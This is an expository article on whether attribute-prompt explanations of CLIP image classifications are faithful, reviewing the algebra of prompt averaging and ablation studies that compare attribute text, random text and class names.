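# Do attribute prompts make CLIP interpretable? External descriptions compared with features from inside the model

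## CLIP and the two places an explanation can come from

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2021. Most earlier classifiers chose from a fixed list of categories learned from hand-labelled photographs. CLIP instead measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so a user can set up a classifier for new categories by typing their names. Other groups have since built similar models. A CLIP-style model is any model with an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors.

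Because CLIP already links images to language, researchers have tried to use language to explain its predictions. Some ask a language model to list the visible properties of each class, then score the image against that list. Others split the vectors that CLIP computes into parts and look for words that fit each part. Both methods produce a few words with a number beside each, but it is not obvious whether either kind of list gives the reason for a prediction.

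### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which is built from two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding, and you can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

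The team trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step, the system computed the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations. It then adjusted its weights to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others, which is why the training is called "contrastive". In effect, the system learned to pick the right caption for each image from 32,768 options, and the right image for each caption.

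The team first tried a system that predicted the caption word by word, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. CLIP only has to match a whole text to a whole image. This is awkward for anyone who wants explanations, because nothing in the objective favours recognising a strawberry by its seeds over recognising it by the writing on the box.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ for the embedding of text $t$,

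$$\cos(f(x), g(t)) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice, CLIP's values fall within a narrow part of that range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to grade image captions and reported no negative cosines, with values generally between about zero and about 0.4.

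To classify a picture without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP compares it with one sentence per class, usually "a photo of a {class}". The score of class $c$ is

$$s(c,x) = \cos\big(f(x),\, g(\text{“a photo of a } c\text{”})\big),$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, converts the scores into probabilities:

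$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s(c,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,s(c',x)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which started at 0.07 and was learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and it seems to have reached that cap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) gives CLIP's final temperature as 1/100, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports exactly 0.01 for every CLIP model it covers. People sometimes say a "temperature of 100" when they mean this multiplier.

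To illustrate the multiplier's effect with invented numbers, suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a strawberry", 0.27 with "a photo of a raspberry" and 0.25 with "a photo of a tomato". A softmax on the raw cosines would give almost equal probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 per cent. After CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100, strawberry gets about 95 per cent and raspberry about 5. The ranking is the same, but every additional 0.01 of cosine multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A prediction that looks very confident can therefore come from a lead of a few hundredths in cosine, and an explanation of the prediction has to account for that lead.

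The wording around the class name also matters. "Crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains both. Radford and colleagues found that the template "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare names. Averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. None of these templates describes what a particular class looks like, so averaging several phrasings helps by itself. This makes the results of any method that averages over descriptions harder to interpret. The best model reached 76.2 per cent on ImageNet without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

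Once the class names are fixed, the text embeddings never change, so they work as the weights of an ordinary linear classifier. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) stack the normalised class embeddings into a matrix $W$ and multiply it by the normalised image embedding to get the class scores. In the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used, each score is a sum of 512 products, and anyone can print these to see exactly how much each coordinate contributed. But nobody knows what a given coordinate stands for, so a list of these contributions explains very little to a person.

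### What would make "red, has seeds" the reason

Suppose CLIP labels a photograph "strawberry", and the software gives the explanation "red, has seeds". The fruit in the photograph is red and has seeds. What else would have to be true for those attributes to be the reason CLIP chose the label?

To begin with, the image encoder must have responded to the colour and the seeds, so that its embedding would have come out differently for a fruit without them. That response must also have helped strawberry against its competitors. Write $w_c$ for the normalised text embedding of class $c$ and $\hat f(x)$ for the normalised image embedding. The lead of strawberry over raspberry is then

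$$\hat f(x)\cdot\big(w_{\text{strawberry}} - w_{\text{raspberry}}\big).$$

Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels in this expression. Redness presumably raises the scores for strawberry and raspberry substantially, so it may be no reason for choosing strawberry over raspberry but most of the reason for choosing strawberry over lemon. If an explanation lists the winner's properties without mentioning the runner-up, readers can't tell which of those properties favored the winner over the runner-up.

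Finally, the lead should depend on the properties named. If someone edits the seeds out of the photograph, the lead should shrink. Suppose instead that the fruit sits in a box with "STRAWBERRIES" printed on the side, and that the prediction holds without the seeds but fails when the print is covered. Then "red, has seeds" would still be true of the picture, but it would be the wrong explanation for the prediction.

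### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the usual terms for this. They wrote about language-processing systems, but the terms apply unchanged to CLIP. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns to write justifications from ones written by humans. This training will probably make the justifications convincing, but it doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

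*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) had already drawn a version of this distinction in computer vision. It separated "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspection explanation, and "because it has red eyes" is a justification. The paper's system wrote justifications because they may be more useful to people who do not know how vision systems work. That seems right for someone learning to identify water birds, but a justification is the wrong kind of explanation for someone who needs to know whether the classifier will still work on next year's photographs.

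Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. So a survey of which explanations users prefer measures plausibility. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlights differ between right and wrong predictions, even though the highlights have nothing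 to do with how the model works.

That leaves testing an explanation against the model's behaviour. One such test, erasure, is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every test on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

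The strawberry box is hypothetical, but similar cases have been found in practice. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar, using a technique that divides the similarity score among pairs of features in the two pictures. For two photographs of garbage trucks, a text logo in the lower left corner contributed to the similarity. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learned from images without captions, relied on the trucks themselves. "A garbage truck" correctly describes both photographs, but a reader could not have learned about the logo from that description.

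These attributions are themselves explanations and might be unfaithful, so the follow-up test is stronger evidence. The team trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representations to separate eight kinds of truck, and it reached 85.0 per cent accuracy. When they pasted a logo onto every image, so that its presence no longer indicated any class, accuracy fell to 80.5 per cent. The drop was modest, so most predictions evidently did not depend on the logo, but some did, and a description of the truck could not have shown which.

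The same team found a more worrying case in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The similarity between chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text-like annotations on the films. A classifier built on those representations was 88.6 per cent accurate overall, but on the more varied of its two image sources it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients without COVID-19.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace the pattern to CLIP's training, where writing, faces and other identifying details help a great deal in matching a picture with its caption. OpenAI had reported a related finding in 2021, after examining single units inside CLIP. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers exploited it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The dog's fur,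 ears and tail were visible but didn't decide the label. Handwriting on a piece of paper was often enough to fool the model.

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can classify well with a class description even when the image does not show the property described.

### Where the words come from and where the numbers come from

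An external explanation takes its words from outside the model, for example from a language model or an automatic captioner. An internal explanation derives from the model's own activations, components or embeddings. Most explanations of CLIP consist of words with numbers attached, and the words and the numbers can have different origins. An explanation can therefore be partly external and partly internal, and drawing on the model's internals does not guarantee that it is faithful.

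Four methods show the range. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to list visual features for each class, then put them into attribute prompts, which are text prompts that contain a described property. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rewrote each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few entries from a fixed vocabulary. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) first found features with a sparse autoencoder and then named them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used text to describe the outputs of attention heads, the parallel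 units inside each attention layer of the image encoder.

| Case | Where the words come from | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute prompts scored by text similarity (Menon and Vondrick) | GPT-3, asked about each class | Cosine between the image embedding and each prompt |
| Fixed word list fitted to an embedding (Bhalla and colleagues) | Frequent words and two-word phrases in web image captions | Weights of the words in a sum that approximates the image embedding |
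| Learned features named afterwards (Rao and colleagues) | The nearest match among 20,000 common English words | Strength of each feature in the autoencoder |
| Outputs of model components described in text (Gandelsman and colleagues) | Sentences that ChatGPT wrote | Each attention head's contribution to the image embedding |

CLIP does not produce text, so the words in the middle column all come from outside it. By the definitions above, the method of Gandelsman and colleagues is therefore both external and internal. All four sets of numbers involve CLIP's embeddings, but they measure different things. The attribute score in the first row measures how similar the finished embedding is to a sentence supplied from outside. The numbers in the other rows divide up something that the model computed. Bhalla and colleagues divide the embedding directly among words that they fixed beforehand, while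 the methods in the last two rows first separate the parts and then find words to describe them.

Menon and Vondrick call their classifier "explainable by construction" because the class score is just the average of the attribute scores. They are right about the averaging step, but it doesn't guarantee that the score for "stripes" measures stripes. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned more generally that interpretability by design is a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation.

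Rao and colleagues also worry that CLIP may be unable to detect some of the things named in a vocabulary chosen in advance. Starting from the model's own features avoids this problem, but the data don't determine a single set of features. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that concepts specified by people or language models have the same mathematical form as features found by sparse autoencoders. Each is a set of directions in the model's vector space, with a coefficient for each direction. They differ in how the directions are chosen. Many different sets reconstruct the same activations equally well, and small changes in an autoencoder's size or training can produce a very different set. Two internal explanations of the same strawberry could therefore list different features and fit CLIP's embedding equally closely.

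## How attribute lists are turned into a classifier

Classifying an image with a list such as "red, has seeds" requires a rule for scoring the image against the list. Menon and Vondrick proposed one in 2022, and many later attribute-prompt methods kept it, changing mainly where the list comes from. With a little algebra, we can separate a class's score under this rule into the part due to the class name and the part the attributes add.

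### From a question to a score

For each class, Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" They also wrote the start of the answer, ending with a hyphen. GPT-3 continues the text it receives, so it usually produced a bulleted list, which a short program could split into separate attributes. Placing one or two sample lists before the question made the format more reliable. The sample for "lemur", which GPT-3 had written, included "long tail", "large eyes" and "clawed hands and feet". Menon and Vondrick did not tune the question further after generating lists for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

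GPT-3 received only the class name, not an image, and some of the attributes it listed were wrong or not visual. For "jackfruit", it listed attributes of taste and smell. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, it described a wasp, because "vespa" is Italian for "wasp". The project page has milder cases, such as "wings that move very quickly" for a hummingbird, which is hard to see in a still photograph.

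Each attribute then goes into a sentence of the form "{class}, which has {attribute}", with "has" replaced by "is" or another verb where the grammar needs it. Menon and Vondrick kept the class name because many attributes are relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". As a result, every prompt for a waffle contains the word "waffle".

The score of a class is the average over its prompts,

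$$s(c,x) = \frac{\phi(d_1,x)+\phi(d_2,x)+\dots+\phi(d_n,x)}{n},$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the prompts for class $c$ and $\phi(d_i,x)$ is the similarity that CLIP computes between prompt $d_i$ and image $x$. The class with the highest average wins. Adding the similarities allows an image to lack some of the attributes and still match the class, and dividing by the number of prompts keeps long lists from winning by their length.

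Menon and Vondrick describe $\phi$ as the log probability that the attribute applies to the image. In practice, $\phi$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the whole sentence containing the attribute, not the attribute alone.

On ImageNet, the method beat a weak baseline, the bare class name, by 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) put "A photo of a" in front of both kinds of prompt and found a gain of 1.1 points for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32). When Menon and Vondrick used CLIP's 80 hand-written templates with both kinds of prompt, the attributes added only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

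The added text makes some difference to accuracy, since unsuitable text can lower it. When Wiktionary definitions replaced GPT-3's lists, accuracy was one to four points lower than with the class name alone. Lists from small language models could also lower accuracy. Menon and Vondrick suspect that definitions seldom describe what a thing looks like, and that small models contain too little information about how things look.

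### What Menon and Vondrick claimed

Menon and Vondrick argued that the method offers explanations as well as accuracy, because the attributes that scored high show why the model chose a class. They wrote that one can know an image was labelled a tiger "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail". They thought the scores also explain why a class lost. In one example, CLIP with bare names mistook an airliner for an albatross, but the attribute classifier chose correctly. They put this down to the classifier finding many features of an airliner and none like a bird's.

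They contrasted this with heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that mattered to a prediction. A heatmap is produced after the decision and may misreport how the model reached it, whereas the attribute scores are used to compute the decision. They also claimed that people can correct the classifier by editing its lists.

The remark about the tiger is a claim about what the image encoder responded to, and averaging the scores cannot show that it is true. The "stripes" prompt could score high because of the stripes, or because the prompt contains the word "tiger" and the picture contains a tiger.

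Their best evidence that descriptions add something comes from a test on two things that became widely known after CLIP was trained: the word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. They added a few pictures of each to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and looked at the ten best matches. The classifier found all the added pictures when it used descriptions, but when it used only names it found just one, a picture of the *Ever Given* with its name painted on the hull. Since the names alone worked so poorly, the descriptions must have supplied most of the useful information.

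However, that information was not necessarily about visible attributes. The lists on Menon and Vondrick's project page mix properties with broader categories, such as "an Italian pastry" for cannoli and "a dish of seafood" for ceviche.

### Other ways to write the descriptions

Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, replaced the attribute list with full sentences. Their method, CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models), asks GPT-3 several questions about each class, such as "What does a platypus look like?", and collects ten answers to each. Each ImageNet class gets 50 sentences. One for the tree frog is "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." CuPL then averages the sentences' embeddings into one vector per class.

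With one large version of CLIP, CuPL reached 76.7 per cent on ImageNet, against 75.5 for the 80 hand-written templates. Menon and Vondrick's method reached 75.0 without those templates, and they reported 76.0 with them. Pratt and colleagues suggest that the method's strict list format reduces accuracy, but grant that it lets users inspect each attribute separately.

Pratt and colleagues also tested whether the sentences changed which parts of an image mattered. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among regions of the image by measuring the effect of including each one. Body parts that the sentences mentioned frequently tended to matter more than they did with the hand-written templates. This is better evidence than accuracy that the content of descriptions matters, but it applies to whole sets of sentences and does not validate any single sentence's score.

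Other methods revise the descriptions using CLIP's results. In *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (Han, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes 30 descriptions per class, and CLIP uses them to classify labelled images. GPT-4 then receives a summary of which classes CLIP confused, replaces the descriptions that seem least useful, and combines the best of several new lists. After ten rounds, average accuracy on nine datasets was 68.1 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent for Menon and Vondrick's lists. The comparison is uneven because only the revised lists drew on labelled images. *ProAPO* (2025) applies a similar search first to the templates and then to the descriptions.

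The revised lists also helped other versions of CLIP, so their benefit did not come only from quirks of one network. But the search selects text that raises accuracy, and a phrase can raise accuracy without CLIP responding to the property it names.

Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024), in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, left out class names, so the whole text vector comes from the attributes. Their search needs labelled images and starts from random words. A language model then proposes new attributes after seeing earlier lists ranked by performance. On five species of manzanita shrub, the classifier scored 58 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for attribute prompts that included the names.

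Descriptions can also be based on images. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has one model describe ten images of each class and another merge the results into a single description. *LMM-Regularized CLIP Embeddings for Image Classification* (2024) averages the text embeddings of image descriptions for each class and uses the averages in training. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses images to select attributes from an existing pool. These descriptions and attributes are still external explanations, even though they depend on images.

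### The algebra of the average

Let $\hat f$ be the image embedding and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the embeddings of a class's prompts, all scaled to length 1. Each cosine is then a dot product, and the average becomes

$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\cdot t_i=\hat f\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i\right)=\hat f\cdot m_c.$$

The mean of the similarities equals the image vector's dot product with the mean text vector $m_c$. Prompt $i$ contributes $\hat f\cdot t_i/n$, and these contributions sum exactly to the mean. The attribute classifier is therefore still linear, with one vector per class, like ordinary CLIP.

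The identity undercuts Menon and Vondrick's argument that averaging similarities makes their method interpretable, unlike ordinary prompt ensembling, which compares an image with an averaged vector. One can split the score from CLIP's 80 templates just as exactly and report how much "a photo of a big waffle" contributed. The split is exact because the score is linear in the prompt vectors, whether or not the prompts describe anything.

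The one real difference is that CuPL and standard CLIP ensembling rescale $m_c$ to length 1, which divides the class score by $\lVert m_c\rVert$. The squared length of $m_c$ is the average cosine over all pairs of prompts, counting each prompt with itself, so more varied prompts produce a shorter vector. If two prompts have a cosine of 0.9, their mean has a length of about 0.975. Rescaling would raise a score of 0.300 to about 0.308, enough to change a close decision. Each prompt's share of the score remains exact because all the shares are divided by the same number.

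The identity does not hold for every variant. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to prompts whose similarity to an image is far from the median for that image. The weights change from image to image, so no fixed vector $m_c$ represents the class, and a prompt's influence depends on the other prompts' scores.

To see what the attributes add, write each prompt vector as the vector of the bare class name, $w_c$, plus a shift:

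$$t_i=w_c+\delta_i,\qquad s(c,x)=\hat f\cdot w_c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\cdot\delta_i.$$

The name term is the same for every prompt of the class, so only the shift can provide evidence specific to an attribute. A waffle's grid may well raise the bare-name similarity too, since CLIP learned the word "waffle" from pictures of waffles, but that would raise the score of the "round shape" prompt by the same amount.

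A shift can also reflect things other than the attribute, such as a longer sentence or different grammar. Roth and colleagues obtained similar accuracy with random words, and Gare and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed without the class names, so the shifts may not measure what their words describe.

### A waffle and a pancake

Suppose CLIP compares a photograph with two classes, each with two attribute prompts. All the similarities below are invented.

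| Class | Text added to the name | Similarity | Shift from bare name |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waffle | none | 0.285 | – |
| Waffle | round shape | 0.290 | +0.005 |
| Waffle | grid pattern | 0.310 | +0.025 |
| Pancake | none | 0.280 | – |
| Pancake | round shape | 0.292 | +0.012 |
| Pancake | stacked | 0.280 | 0.000 |

The scores for the bare names are used only for comparison. Averaging the attribute prompts gives a score of 0.300 for waffle and 0.286 for pancake, a gap of 0.014. The names account for 0.005 of this gap. The other 0.009 comes from adding the attributes, which raises the average score by 0.015 for waffle and 0.006 for pancake.

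With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the gap becomes 1.4, and the softmax gives waffle a probability of about 80 per cent. The names alone would have given it about 62 per cent. The attributes therefore raise the probability in this example, but an explanation that lists only attributes omits the contribution of the names, which is more than a third of the gap.

A bar chart of the raw scores would hide this. Waffle's bars would be almost the same height, 0.290 for "round shape" and 0.310 for "grid pattern", because waffle scores 0.285 without any attribute. Yet "grid pattern" raises waffle's score by 0.025, five times as much as "round shape" does. "Round shape" favours pancake, because it raises pancake's similarity by more than waffle's, but a reader who saw only the bars for waffle, the winning class, would take it for a reason to choose waffle.

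Real displays have the same problem. Menon and Vondrick's project page shows a breakfast burrito with a score of 31.4 (cosine similarity multiplied by 100). Its attribute scores range from 30.7 for "cheese" to 32.2 for "eggs", and 31.4 is their average. The display gives no score for the name alone, so readers cannot work out the shifts.

Adding that score would help, but the split would still depend on the reference text. If "a photo of a waffle" scored 0.290 and replaced the bare name as waffle's reference, the shift for "round shape" would drop from 0.005 to zero, even though the prediction would not change.

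### Where the transparency ends

Once CLIP has produced the similarities, anyone can calculate by hand the average for each class, each prompt's share of it, and which class scores highest. But the similarities come from two neural networks, and the averages don't show why either network produced the vector it did.

When Menon and Vondrick looked at the images that best matched particular prompts, they found that "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" favoured stock photos of jaguars, especially ones with the word "stock" printed on them. In the class average, a similarity raised by the printed word counts as much as one raised by the animal's build.

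## Whether the attribute words or the class name do the work

Researchers have tested how much the class name and the attribute each contribute to a prompt by keeping the name and replacing the attribute with nonsense, or by keeping the attribute and deleting the name. Accuracy generally falls much more when the name is deleted than when the attribute is nonsense. This suggests that the class name supplies most of the evidence, although the attributes do carry some information.

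### Random text in place of attributes

Roth and colleagues ran the nonsense test in 2023 with a method called WaffleCLIP. It keeps the sentence form of Menon and Vondrick's prompts but fills the attribute slot with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), and it averages 30 such prompts per class. They put "A photo of a" in front of every prompt and used eight datasets, including ImageNet and datasets of bird species, satellite images, dishes and textures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three versions of CLIP.

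| Text added after the class name | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| GPT-3's attributes for that class | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| One random set of GPT-3 attributes, the same for every class | 58.16 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |

With ViT-B/32, GPT-3's attributes raised accuracy by 1.22 points and random text raised it by 1.23. With the other two versions of CLIP, random text scored 0.2 and 0.6 points lower than the attributes.

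For the shared-set row, Roth and colleagues pooled all the attributes GPT-3 had written for a dataset, drew a few at random and attached the same few to every class. A shared list can't describe how the classes differ, but it still kept between two thirds and nearly all of the gain.

Even some of the genuine lists described the wrong thing. For a dataset of aircraft, GPT-3 gave the A300 "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", apparently describing a camera. It described the Tornado, a fighter jet, as a "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud". Adding that dataset's lists still raised accuracy from 25.0 to 26.9 per cent.

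### Prompt averaging as the rival explanation

Why would nonsense help? Suppose each class has an ideal text vector $u_c$, the one that best matches its images. Any single prompt misses it by an error that depends on the wording, so $t_i = u_c + \varepsilon_i$. The average of $n$ prompts is then

$$m_c = u_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i .$$

Errors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the average lies closer to $u_c$ than a typical single prompt does. This cancellation does not depend on the added text being true of the class, or even meaningful. In practice, prompts for a class all contain its name, so they share some error that averaging cannot remove.

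Roth and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the text vectors without changing the words, but this did not help. Under the model above, this is probably because noise centred on one prompt's vector averages back to that vector, including its error. Getting a different error requires running different text through the encoder.

They then tried to remove averaging from the attribute method by scoring each class on its single best-matching prompt. They reasoned that if CLIP could use the attributes, the most suitable one should be enough. Over eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05 to 54.74 per cent, just below plain CLIP's 55.01.

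This seems to me the weakest of their tests, because a single accidental high score can set a class's maximum, and longer lists have more chances of producing one. The result also depends on the list. When Ma and colleagues used labelled images to choose the attributes, the maximum rule reached 68.3 per cent on flowers, compared with 64.0 for the average over GPT-3's own lists.

As with ViT-B/32, the gain from attribute prompts for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP depends on the baseline. On ImageNet, Gare and colleagues found a gain of about 4 points over the bare class name, while Roth and colleagues found only 1.5 points when both kinds of prompt included "A photo of a".

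### Signs that CLIP does respond to the attributes

Attributes can affect CLIP's predictions even if random text matches their average accuracy. Roth and colleagues swapped whole attribute lists between classes, so that each class had a coherent description of something else. Average accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 58.56 to 55.03 per cent, below plain CLIP. Accuracy was lower with false descriptions than with meaningless ones, so something in the text must affect CLIP's predictions.

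The effect varied widely between datasets, though. Swapping the lists lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on satellite images and 5.6 on textures. On 200 species of birds, which people rely heavily on field marks to identify, accuracy was 52.5 per cent with both the right and the wrong lists.

Roth and colleagues concluded that GPT-3's attributes add something to random text. The attributes changed more of plain CLIP's predictions than random text did, including on datasets where random text was more accurate. The two also worked better together. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 58.57 to 60.21 per cent when GPT-3's attributes were added to the random text, but part of that rise came from also adding a general category word, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". Random text with the category word already reached 59.47 per cent, so the attributes added about 0.7 points. With ViT-L/14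 and no category word, adding attributes to random text raised accuracy by about 0.6 points.

On satellite images, the category word "land use" raised CLIP's accuracy from 40.8 to 48.9 per cent, but the word "food" raised it almost as much, to 47.8. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a word's meaning produced it, even when the word fits the images.

Smaller edits to the attributes matter less than swapping whole lists. Buettner and Kovashka (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*, deleted the adjectives from GPT-3's descriptions or replaced them with random ones, so a toucan might be described as a pink bird. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for the ImageNet classes, neither change made a significant difference to Menon and Vondrick's method. But accuracy dropped by about 4 points when each class had only one descriptive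 sentence and its adjectives were wrong.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, deleted the class names, pooled the remaining phrases of all classes and represented each image by its similarity to every phrase. They then checked whether images that were neighbours under this representation were also neighbours according to DINOv2, a separate vision model. GPT-3's attributes agreed with DINOv2 considerably better than random text did, even though the two kinds of text gave comparable accuracy when the class names were present. So the attribute phrases do sort images by something visible, but ordinary accuracy tests don't show this.

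### Attributes without the class name

Gare and colleagues tested how well CLIP classifies images using the attribute phrases alone. They kept GPT-3's lists but removed the class name from each prompt, so "waffle, which has a grid pattern" became "grid pattern". Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5 to 15.5 per cent.

Others had found similar drops. *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy fell sharply without the label, and that adding more attributes helped only when the label was absent. When Buettner and Kovashka replaced every class name with "object", accuracy fell by as much as 40.5 points. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) replaced names with a general word such as "bird" on six datasets of closely related classes. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/32, in per cent, on three of them.

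| Dataset | Name only | Name and short attributes | Short attributes only | Full sentences, no name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds | 51.5 | 51.5 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Pets | 81.6 | 87.3 | 16.0 | 42.9 |
| Food | 62.1 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 55.7 |

For birds, adding short attributes to the class name did not help, and the attributes did very little by themselves. Full sentences worked better, especially for food, perhaps because a list of ingredients comes close to naming the dish.

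GPT-3's phrases gave 15.5 per cent accuracy, about 155 times the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of that gain must come from the broader categories in GPT-3's lists, but probably not all of it.

The name alone scored 55.3 per cent, the attributes alone 15.5 and both together 59.5. The two sources overlap, so their contributions can't be added together, and the 44-point drop from deleting the name doesn't measure the attributes' share of the original result either. It does show that the attributes alone are far from sufficient. When the name is present, the attributes' contribution is the gain over a good name-only prompt, which was about 1.5 points for this version of CLIP. Averaging could account for most of that gain.

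Deleting the class name is also a harsh test, because many classes share "four legs" and relative terms such as "long" mean little without the name. A classifier could use the name to interpret the attribute and still depend on the attribute, but then replacing the attribute with nonsense should have hurt performance more than it did. Either result alone could be explained even if the classifier depends on the attributes, but it is much harder to explain both that way.

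### Attributes chosen with the help of images

Gare and colleagues attribute the problem to GPT-3 writing its lists without images, which meant it could only describe the typical case. Their example is the strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes. GPT-3 describes a strawberry as a small red fruit with green leaves, but every strawberry there is a colourless line drawing. When they chose attributes by looking at the sketches, they got phrases such as "heart-shaped" and "dotted".

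The explanation in this example is plausible but cannot be faithful. If CLIP labels one of these drawings "strawberry", it is not because the fruit is red, no matter how high the "red" prompt scores.

Gare and colleagues say that attributes an image doesn't show, such as colours in a sketch, count against the right class. When the prompt included the class name, this harm did not show up in overall accuracy. GPT-3's lists raised accuracy on the sketches from 31.6 to 33.8 per cent, even though they mention colours that the sketches lack. The words "A photo of a" raised it from the same baseline to 33.3 per cent, even though none of the images is a photo.

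Their remedy is to use images to select the attributes. They use CLIP to score labelled ImageNet training images against a large pool of phrases that contain no class names. They then train a linear classifier on those scores, use it to rank the phrases for each class, and keep the top few. When the prompts contained only the five top-ranked phrases for each class, the results on ImageNet were as follows.

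| Prompts without class names | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3's list for each class | 15.5 |
| Five phrases per class, chosen from GPT-3's phrases | 19.4 |
| Five phrases per class, chosen from a larger pool | 23.8 |
| No cap on phrases, larger pool, 16 images per class | 45.5 |

The increase from 15.5 to 19.4 is the clearest evidence, because the pool of phrases stayed the same and only the selection from it changed. GPT-3 had written useful phrases but attached them to the wrong classes or mixed them with useless ones.

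Gare and colleagues go further, claiming that selection, not vocabulary, makes attributes informative, but their results don't support this. With no cap on the number of attributes, selection from GPT-3's phrases reached only 18.1 per cent, while the same procedure with the larger pool reached 45.5. Vocabulary accounts for most of that improvement. Removing the cap also loses the short list that made the method attractive as an explanation, and they acknowledge that the limit of five improves readability.

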